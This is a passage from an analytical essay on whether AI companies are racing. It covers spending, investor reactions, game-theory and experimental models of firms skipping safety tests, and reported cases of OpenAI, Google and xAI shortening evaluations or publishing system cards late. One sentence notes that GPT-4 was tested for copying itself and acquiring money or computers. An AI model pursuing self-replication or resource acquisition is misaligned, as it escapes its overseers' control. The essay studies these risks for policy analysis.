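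Meta is a clearer case because it has no large cloud business, so a backlog of outside orders can't explain its spending. It plans to spend about 3.6 times as much in 2026 as it did in 2024, an increase close to Alphabet's and larger than Amazon's or Microsoft's. According to Financial Express' *Big Tech Earnings Report* (2026), Li said in April 2026 that Meta had underestimated its own need for computing. When analysts asked that day how the spending would pay off, Zuckerberg said Meta had no "very precise plan" for how each product would grow. In October 2025 he had said that Meta should build early to be ready for "the most optimistic cases", in which superintelligence arrives soon, a remark quoted in Transformer's *The markets aren’t bracing for an AI crash*.

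That is a bet on a large reward for being ready first, so it fits a technology race better than copying. But even Meta has some demand for computing of its own. It uses AI to choose advertisements, and its revenue grew by 26% in the September quarter. The Muse assistant needed so much computing that Meta had not yet been able to offer it worldwide.

Demand probably explains most of the increase in the three cloud companies' spending since 2024, and part of that demand comes from rivalry among their customers. Fear of being left behind seems to matter more for Meta. No internal emails from these years have come out that would settle this, so the size of Richardson's *k* remains a guess.

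### Investors and the bubble argument

Investors sold Google shares in February 2023 because the company seemed slow to release a chatbot. By late 2025 they had begun to sell shares in companies because of their spending, starting with Meta. Its shares fell by as much as 14% in October 2025 after it announced larger spending plans, while Alphabet's rose after a similar announcement. The same happened in April 2026, and City AM's *Big Tech results* attributes the difference to Google's increasingly profitable cloud business.

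Cloud revenue was soon no longer enough to reassure Alphabet's investors. In July 2026 the company reported a record quarterly profit and raised its spending forecast by $15 billion, and its shares fell by more than 7%, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). In October they fell by 12% in one day because advertising had slowed and free cash flow was negative, even though cloud revenue had doubled. Microsoft's shares rose that week. In *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*, Martin (2026) concludes that investors were more worried about how companies were paying for AI than about whether customers wanted it.

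In Richardson's terms, shareholders have become part of the burden. They have less influence over Meta because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. In October 2026 Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares, which will let it raise money and pay staff without weakening his control.

People who call the boom a bubble argue that share prices and spending plans are based on profits that will never arrive. According to Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026), the European Central Bank cites forecasts that America's largest technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion by 2030, and found that most of the large cloud companies were already spending more cash than they generated. Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026) reports that Axios compared up to $7 trillion of investment with at most $3.6 trillion of revenue. Comparing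 total investment with revenue by the same date is somewhat unfair, because data centres built in 2029 will earn most of their money later. But the chips in them, unlike railways, will not last long enough to be useful if customers take decades to arrive.

AI companies' shares fell sharply in November after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Two weeks later the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 10% in a week, partly because of high interest rates and a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal thinks a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers has already burst, but says nobody can yet tell whether the larger bubble around AI as a whole is deflating too. Croucher argues that investors could lose a great deal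 even if AI succeeds.

A bubble would not settle whether the companies are racing, because firms can overbuild by copying each other or by all believing the same mistaken forecast. But it would affect their ability to continue. If lenders and shareholders became unwilling to pay for data centres, every company would find them harder to fund at the same time, and all might slow down without an agreement. The companies that depend most on borrowed money would have to stop first, whatever their view of safety or the future of AI. Microsoft still has spare cash, while the software company Oracle, a large builder of data centres for OpenAI, has a credit rating one step above junk at one agency.

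### Apple's choice to stay out

Apple is the best test of whether a large technology company can decline to take part, because it had the money to compete but chose not to spend it that way. Its capital expenditure in the financial year to September 2025 was $12.7 billion, about a tenth of Amazon's, though this excludes the servers it rents. It spent around $90 billion buying back its own shares.

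Apple tried to build its own models, with poor results. It announced a more capable version of its assistant, Siri, in June 2024, but postponed the release in March 2025. It then lost Pang and several of his colleagues to Meta. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg News had reported a price of about $1 billion a year, which neither company confirmed. If that is right, Apple's annual payment for a model near the frontier is about 1% of Google's capital expenditure in 2025.

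Customers hardly seemed to mind the delay. Apple's market value passed $4 trillion in October 2025, and its revenue for the last three months of that year was a record of nearly $144 billion. So a large company could stay out of the competition for frontier models for at least three years after ChatGPT's release and keep its position.

But Apple could stay out only because other companies were building models. It needed Google to build a good one, and having OpenAI and Anthropic as possible alternatives helped it negotiate. It also earns its money from phones, which people buy for many reasons. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing and would have to turn away customers if they stopped building data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic have little to sell except their models.

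Meta most closely resembles Apple, with billions of users, an extremely profitable business and no need to rent out computers. The Information reported in August 2025 that leaders of Meta's new laboratory had discussed using Google's or OpenAI's models in its apps, so licensing was an option for Meta too. But Zuckerberg had reasons to dislike licensing. In 2021 Apple changed its rules on how iPhone apps track their users, and Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in revenue the following year. He has often complained since then about depending on another company's platform. That history helps explain his spending, but it also suggests that Meta could have avoided much of the expense if he had been willing to rely on a competitor.

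## How a race, or the belief in one, affects safety

When technology companies copy each other's spending and build too many data centres, their shareholders bear most of the loss. If they copied each other in cutting safety tests, much of the damage could fall on people who own no shares and have never used the product. The evidence on whether companies have cut tests is in the record of particular releases. Researchers have also used simple mathematical models to show what would make a careful company careless, though these models can't prove that Google and OpenAI are racing.

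### Two firms and a safety test

Suppose two equally able firms compete for a prize worth 100. Each must decide whether to carry out a long safety test or skip it. The numbers are only an illustration:

- If both test, or both skip, each wins half the time.
- A firm that skips the test beats a firm that does it 80% of the time.
- When a firm that skipped the test wins, there is a 10% chance of disaster. A disaster voids the prize and costs each firm a further amount, D, no matter which of them caused it.

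If both firms test, each can expect 50 on average. If only one skips testing, it wins 80% of the time and 90% of those wins are safe, so it can expect 72 minus 8% of D, while the firm that tests can expect 20 minus 8% of D. If both skip testing, each can expect 45 minus 10% of D.

Both firms do better when both test than when both skip, whatever D is. What they will actually do is another matter:

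| Cost of a disaster to each firm (D) | Best choice if the rival tests | Best choice if the rival skips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 275 | Skip | Skip | Both skip |
| 275 to 1,250 | Test | Skip | Depends on what each expects |
| Above 1,250 | Test | Test | Both test |

If the rival tests, skipping testing raises the expected prize by 22 (from 50 to 72) and the expected loss by 8% of D, so the gain and loss are equal when D is 275. If the rival skips testing, skipping it too raises the expected prize by 25 (from 20 to 45) but adds only two percentage points to the chance of a disaster, because the rival might cause one anyway. The gain and loss are then equal when D is 1,250.

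In the middle range, belief in a race can create one. If D is 600, two firms that both test expect to gain 50 each, and two that both skip testing expect to lose 15 each. If only one firm skips, it expects to gain 24, and its rival, which tests, expects to lose 28. So a firm that is sure what its rival will do should do the same. A firm that is unsure should skip testing if it thinks the chance that its rival will skip is above two in three.

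Suppose two firms both intend to run safety tests, but each keeps hearing from investors and journalists that everyone in the industry is cutting corners. If both believe it, both skip the tests. Each then learns that the other skipped them and concludes that it was right to worry.

A firm should skip testing if it thinks its rival is likely enough to skip, and that threshold depends heavily on D. It is 10% when D is 300 and 92% when D is 1,000.

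Who pays for the disaster also matters. If the law charged the whole of D to the firm that caused it, the lower limit would stay at 275 but the upper one would fall from 1,250 to 500. Careful firms would no longer pay for their rivals' mistakes, so they would have more reason to test even when a rival skipped testing. However, the effect of liability is limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A developer that owns little except its models has less to lose in a disaster than Google, which has a search business. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, a larger one costs its owners nothing extra.

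### Conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies would prefer to take fewer risks than competition pushes them to take. They name five conditions that make it easier for such companies to hold back together. Each corresponds to something in the example:

| Condition | In the two-firm example |
|---|---|
| High trust | Each firm expects the other to test |
| Shared upside | Both gain if both test |
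| Low exposure | A firm that tests alone does not lose much |
| Low advantage | A firm that skips alone does not gain much |
| Shared downside | Both lose badly if both skip |

These conditions can work against each other. A worse disaster increases the shared downside, which favours cooperation, but it also increases the careful firm's exposure if that firm suffers in the disaster too.

The same paper suggests four ways to make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: correct mistaken beliefs about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of the work to outside oversight, and reward companies that meet safety standards. Oversight probably builds the most trust, because an outsider who has seen the tests is more convincing to a rival than a company's own promise to test. A company that planned to skip testing would make the same promise.

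Without an agreement, customers could still reward the more careful company, but Askell and colleagues expected them to be a weak check on AI companies because few customers can judge how safe a complex model is. Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. In 2018, for example, Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians as well as drivers, and the pedestrians had no say in which cars the drivers bought.

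### Unequal teams and the danger of knowing too much

Real companies differ in ability, and they can shorten a test as well as skip it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a model that allows for both. It has these variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's ability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
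- *s* is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 to 1.

Each team's score is its ability minus its safety, *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and *1 − e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. OpenAI's founders felt roughly this way in 2017 about an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis.

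The number *µ* determines how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that gives up all safety adds 1 to its score. If *µ* is close to 0, the teams are almost equally able and the least careful one wins, so every team ends up taking no precautions. If *µ* is large, a weaker team usually can't make up the difference in ability by taking risks.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Suppose all choose the same safety level and one team considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s × e* to it. But it had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the change has only made a disaster more likely, by *ε*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

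*se/µ = 1/n*, so *s = µ/(en)*

With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the formula gives a safety level above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own ability, and for teams that all know each other's. With *µ* at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

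| Teams and enmity | No team knows any ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely in this model. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. With *µ* at 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

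Surprisingly, teams that know nothing about anyone's ability are always at least as safe as teams that know something. When everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, that level is only 0.3. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to take enough risk to overtake it. Teams that know nothing can't react to a close rival in this way.

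"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) suggested that real developers were close to knowing nothing about who was ahead, because nobody could tell how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores with each new AI system, and Epoch AI ranks the results. The best system has typically kept first place for about seven weeks. Developers can now see who leads and that the lead is small, which is the dangerous case in the paper's model.

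Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements, so the danger of sharing information does not mean companies should hide everything. In their model, the danger comes from information about ability, whereas in the two-firm example a firm decides to test because it has evidence that its rival is being careful.

They favour mergers, joint projects and anything else that reduces enmity. By that standard, Google's stake in Anthropic ought to help a little, since Google would share in Anthropic's success.

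The percentages in the table come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. The model assumes one race, one winner and an AI so powerful that building it first decides the outcome. So far, the top companies have taken turns in the lead. If second place is nearly as good as first, teams have much less reason to give up safety than the model assumes. The model fits better if one company could get far ahead of the others by automating AI research.

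### When regulation helps and when it harms

If competition makes companies careless, a rule that forces all of them to be careful would help only under certain conditions, according to *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019).

In their model, teams work through many rounds towards a large prize and earn some income on the way. A careful team pays for safety in each round and moves at a speed of 1. A careless team saves that money and moves faster, at speed *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings. Teams tend to copy whichever teams have been earning more, rather than calculate their best move, so profitable strategies spread.

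When the prize is large and close, the income teams earn before reaching it hardly matters. Two teams share the prize whether both are careful or both are careless, but careless teams reach it *s* times faster and each keeps its share only with probability *1 − p*. Carelessness is therefore better for the teams as a group if *s(1 − p)* is greater than 1.

But carelessness can spread even when it is worse for the group, because a careless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize and leaves the other with nothing. Two teams of the same kind get half the prize each. A careless team's winnings are always multiplied by *s(1 − p)*. If a team is equally likely to meet either kind, careful teams do better on average only if *3s(1 − p)* is less than 1.

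For a careless team that is 50% faster, the two conditions give three zones:

| Chance of a setback | Better for the teams as a group | What spreads by copying | Effect of a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness | Harms |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Carelessness | Helps |
| Above 78% | Care | Care | Makes little difference |

A rule helps over a wider range of risks when cutting corners saves little time. If carelessness makes a team only 10% faster, a rule helps whenever the chance of a setback is between 9% and 70%. The range is also wider with more than two teams, because it takes only one careless team to beat all the careful ones.

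The advice changes if the prize is a long way off. Teams' payoffs then come mostly from what they earn in each round, and careful teams usually do well. If the risk is low, teams can even be too careful, and Han and colleagues conclude that encouraging faster work would then leave them better off. A regulator would therefore need to know whether the prize is near, which companies and their critics disagree about.

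A more serious problem with using this model to argue against regulation is that it leaves out harm to anyone but the competitors. A rule "harms" in the model when it lowers the teams' average payoff. In the main version, only the careless team suffers from its setback. In other versions competitors share the damage, and the result for a near prize is the same. With a 20% chance of a setback, a safety rule would lower the average payoff. If the setback could kill people outside the companies, hardly any government would consider the lower payoff a good reason to do without the rule.

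### An experiment with 340 players

These models represent teams with equations. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested a similar race with real people. Of the 471 participants recruited online, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions.

Each participant played a company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could then lose everything earned in the game. This risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum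 of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers registered two main predictions before they began, and neither came true. They expected fewer unsafe choices with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but players in both groups chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time. They also expected players' attitudes to risk to affect their play, but choices in a separate betting task did not predict unsafe play. They added the 10% group later, and its members made unsafe choices 64% of the time.

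The results that gave the paper its title are weaker evidence because the researchers found them by looking through the data afterwards. The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. If the opponent had made an unsafe choice in the previous round, a player's odds of making one were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical method. Someone who would otherwise have played unsafely half the time would do so 65% to 70% of the time. In a regression that the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

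The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). If the player had just made an unsafe choice and the opponent a safe one, being ahead was instead associated with more unsafe play.

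The scoring may explain some of the risk-taking. Against an opponent who always plays safely, a player can win by half a step with a single unsafe choice. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries only a 10% chance of losing everything and raises the expected result from 59 points to about 99. So players had good reason to be slightly less careful than their opponent, even in the group with the highest risk.

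Every player had a rival and the same prize, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, not the opponent or the public. Players also decided alone, with only a few pounds at stake, whereas companies have boards, lawyers and safety staff who can object. But the copying resembles the middle range of the two-firm example, where each firm's best choice is whatever it expects the other to do, so it is a plausible warning about companies, though not much more.

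### What 272 experts expected

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of risk from AI over the following five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The study had three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons, and may then change their answers.

One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", which the study defined as AI developers or states hurrying to gain an advantage and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity rating was 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), tied for the highest with two other risks: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

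The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6% (margin of error 12.0% to 21.6%) if companies and governments carried on as before, and at 7% if they took practical and affordable precautions. That was one of the largest falls in the study, so the experts may think this danger is easier to reduce than most. But Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk with a high starting figure can fall further. They also described the precautions only briefly, so different experts may have imagined quite different measures.

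In this study, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy. The financial threshold is rather low for this industry, since Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend about seven times that amount on their assets in 2026 alone. A badly timed bust could therefore meet the definition through financial losses alone.

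The experts rated severity only for risks in their own field. When all of them named the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Specialists in competition may understand it better than others, or they may have chosen the subject because it already worried them.

The experts are also not an independent check on the theories. Han, who worked on both the 2019 model and the experiment, is one of the study's many authors, a large number of whom also served on the panel. The figures are best read as a summary of what people who study AI risks believe. They support the view that racing is among the more serious dangers, but the definition already assumed that hurrying makes unsafe releases more likely.

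### The case against calling it a race

If believing in a race can lead two careful firms to skip their tests, people who spread that belief are partly responsible for the result. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge made an early version of this criticism in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018).

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that describing AI development as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. It encourages competitors to see each other as threats, and it makes slow, open discussion of how to use and govern AI seem like a luxury. If a real race follows, the competitors may neglect safety, and rival states may come closer to war. The winner, if there is one, may hold more power than anyone should. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted AI researchers to describe the work instead as something that countries and companies could do together for everyone's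 benefit.

Han and colleagues took up the idea, saying that the way people talk about the race might strongly affect its outcome, though their model leaves this out. Askell and colleagues also saw a similar danger in their own method. They analyse companies as if profit were their only motive, although they don't believe it, and warn that treating companies this way can lead them to care only about profit.

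Ó hÉigeartaigh's later work deals mainly with the supposed race between the United States and China. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter in a 2026 book, he questions how far the talk of a race for superintelligence matches what China is doing. In April 2026 he and three co-authors followed it with *When the Chips Are Down*, whose subtitle puts "AI Race" in quotation marks. It covers how people and companies in the technology industry influence the rivalry between the two countries.

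*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the two governments. It finds no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and it advises the United States not to provoke a race by behaving as if one were under way. The main danger it identifies is that both sides would lower their safety standards and lose control of the technology. If executives cite China to resist safety rules and overstate the Chinese effort, their companies would be giving up safety to beat a competitor that is not trying to win the same race.

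Race talk plausibly changes behaviour, but there is little direct evidence that it does. The experiment with 340 players didn't test this, because all of them read that they were in a "technological race" and no group got neutral instructions for comparison. The history of the companies offers some indirect support. In 2016, for example, Musk's fear of DeepMind led OpenAI to raise its pay offers, which shows that a belief about a rival changed how much a company spent, but not how much it tested.

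### When denying the race misleads

Someone who thinks the race is real could argue that the critics overstate the importance of wording. Google reorganized its teams within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and Microsoft invested in OpenAI because Google was ahead. Calling this "innovation" or "a shared effort" would not have made either company less worried about its rival. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted part of this argument in 2018, when they wrote that talk of a race also reflected real changes, including competition between companies for a small number of researchers.

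The two-firm example shows when this answer is right. If a disaster would cost each firm only 100, well below 275, both have reason to skip the test whatever they believe about each other. If both skip it, each can expect 35. If someone persuades one of them that there is no race and it tests alone, it can expect only 12, while its rival can expect 64. The careful firm is then worse off, its rival is better off, and the risk of a disaster has fallen only from 10% to 8%. These firms need a rule that binds both of them, or a much higher cost for causing a disaster, but people who believe that nobody is racing will see little reason to support either.

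Denying that there is a race can also serve a company's interests, because regulators who believe the denial may leave testing to the company's own judgement. Some of those who warn most loudly about a race, including Armstrong and colleagues, do so because they want the competitors to cooperate. Britain, the United States and Japan could limit their battleships by treaty in 1922 partly because they all admitted they had been building ships to compete with each other.

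So the critics are right about firms in the middle range and wrong about firms below it. Nobody knows which range real companies are in, and it probably differs between them. The short leads of the past two years suggest that a firm gains little by skipping a test to be first, which would put it in the middle range or above. A company that expects the first automated AI researcher to decide the race will think the prize is far larger. If the prize is ten times as large and the cost of a disaster stays the same, the limits of 275 and 1,250 become 2,750 and 12,500, and a firm that would have tested in the original example now skips the test.

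It would help to specify what companies are or aren't racing over, because they can compete hard over release dates, researchers and chips while all carrying out the same safety tests. A journalist who reports that OpenAI brought forward a launch because of Google is describing a reaction to a rival. That OpenAI shortened a safety test to launch earlier is a separate claim, and Google would have reason to shorten its own tests in response only if it believed that claim.

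## Safety testing and safety rules under competitive pressure

OpenAI shortened its safety tests between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have each weakened or dropped an earlier promise to pause if their models became too dangerous, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale AI risks. Competition is an obvious explanation, but a company may also cut a test to save money, because its managers are impatient, or because software can now do in a day what once took people weeks.

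### Waiting in 2022 and 2023

In 2022, Anthropic held back a version of Claude from public release and used it for safety research. When it opened Claude to the public in March 2023, it explained that the gap between Claude and what people could already use had narrowed. OpenAI had by then released ChatGPT, so holding Claude back no longer achieved much. Companies later wrote the same reasoning into their safety rules, arguing that caution does little good if a rival is not cautious.

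OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. In between, more than 50 outside specialists looked for dangerous or false answers, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire money or computers. OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up competition in AI. The forecasters expected that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would reduce the effect, but OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. By the official release, some of the public had already been using the model for five weeks in Microsoft's new Bing.

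OpenAI had time for these tests because no other company had released a comparable model. It had lost that advantage by the spring of 2024.

### A week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a faster model that could hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. One member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to finish the tests but was not a good way to do them. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it recognized that the launch had been stressful.

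Google's annual developer conference began the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. The Wall Street Journal later reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch before the conference. If so, this is the clearest known case of a company shortening a safety test because of a rival. The sources also said that a later analysis had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. But in its system card, a report on the model's tests and risks, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness just inside the "medium" level, which its rules permitted. OpenAI published the card in August, almost three months after the launch.

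OpenAI wanted that date because of Google's conference, but the conference doesn't explain why OpenAI's managers refused to move it. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned that week. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", blaming OpenAI's priorities rather than Google.

### The reports of April 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine o3, its newest model, compared with up to six months for GPT-4. A person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

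OpenAI revised its safety rules a few days after the reports, and The Decoder pointed out the timing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every new frontier model goes through automated tests. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether to order slower checks, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model. OpenAI says it made the change because new training methods let it improve models more often, and its tests need to keep up.

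OpenAI's explanation is partly convincing, because a modest update needs less testing than a new model. However, automated tests mostly check for problems that someone has already thought of, and the abilities that took two months to find in GPT-4 were presumably ones that nobody had thought to look for. OpenAI was also shortening its tests when it expected its models to become more dangerous. It wrote in the same document that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm.

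The Financial Times' sources blamed competition. Altman himself had given better evidence in January 2025. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and very cheap model, he wrote publicly that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He did not mention tests, but an earlier release leaves less time for them unless testing also starts earlier.

OpenAI has since improved its outside testing, and in 2026 it earned the best marks for assessing risks in the Future of Life Institute's index. But it told the institute that outside testers had finished only after "some period of broad internal use" of the model by its own staff.

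### Models released before their safety documents

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, three weeks later. Google had promised governments that it would publish such reports for important new models. It said that it had tested the model before release, that the release was only "experimental", and that the documents would follow. Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, told the news site TechCrunch that Google was launching models more often to keep up with the industry. Her remark does not show that Google skipped any tests, and writing up finished tests in time for the launch would hardly have slowed the company down.

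In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

xAI took longer than Google. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August. It had also missed its own deadline of 10 May for a finished safety framework, a set of published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called its conduct irresponsible. They worked for competitors, but their own employers did usually publish such reports at launch. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 that May together with a system card of about 120 pages.

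All these companies faced much the same competition, so competition alone cannot explain why xAI published Grok 4's model card six weeks after releasing the model, while Anthropic published its cards on release day. The companies' priorities and the size of their safety staff probably mattered more. No public document links xAI's delay to a rival's launch.

A company that publishes its safety report late may still have tested on time, but until the report appears, rivals can't tell how careful it was and may assume it was careless.

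Companies have become less open in general, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other American universities score how much developers disclose about their models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed their criteria and added companies, including xAI, which scored 14, so the real decline may be smaller. The scores also don't follow competition closely. Neither IBM nor the image company Midjourney builds frontier models, but IBM scored 95 and Midjourney scored 14.

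### Rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Most frameworks require a company to have certain safeguards before it releases a model that can do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. At higher capability levels, the company must have safeguards before it continues training the model.

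Here the companies copied each other's precautions. OpenAI's 2025 framework credits Anthropic's policy for the format of two of its internal reports, and Meta's for some of its criteria. But the companies also adopted similar exceptions:

| Date | Company | How rivals can affect the rules |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
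| February 2025 | Meta | Its strictest limits cover only models that "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, which may exclude a model no more dangerous than a rival's |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its use of its own rules may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |
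| February 2026 | Anthropic | It promises to delay a very capable model only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are careful too |

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say that this kind of exception applies to "all the developers", but they quote no such clause from xAI. Their complaint about xAI is the more basic one that no procedure connects its danger thresholds to its release decisions. Without such a procedure, a competitor clause would make little difference.

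OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. It applies when another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI research, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but only on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
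- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and shares information to prove it.

The second condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack. They try OpenAI first, and everyone it stops then tries a rival. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts and the rival's stop 40%, five people get help from OpenAI and 57 from the rival, for a total of 62. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until they stopped only 50%, 50 people would get help from OpenAI and 30 from the rival, for a total of 80. OpenAI would still be more careful than its rival, but the overall risk would have risen by almost a third. In this example, relaxing the safeguards would leave the risk unchanged only if the rival stopped nobody.

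But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the four conditions, and its leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. In its ordinary reviews, the group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The four conditions do not apply to this part of the review.

Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, was among the clause's critics in Fortune (2025). The institute's reviewers argue that such exceptions encourage a race to the bottom. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts is some protection against this, since a rumour about a rival would not be enough to use the clause. The clause shows that OpenAI expected it might have to respond to careless rivals, but the company does not appear to have announced any use of it.

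In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its framework, although that ability had caused trouble with GPT-4o. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that society as a whole would have to deal with much of the problem. Its explanation did not mention competitors.

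### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy contained the best-known promise of this kind. The company's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described it as a commitment to pause training or delay releases whenever its models outgrew its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, summarizes the old policy in the same way. A footnote contained an exception that applied if rivals were careless.

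Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and set public safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". It thinks every developer of dangerous models should also have to make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe, but it no longer promises to meet that standard alone.

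An appendix sets out when Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

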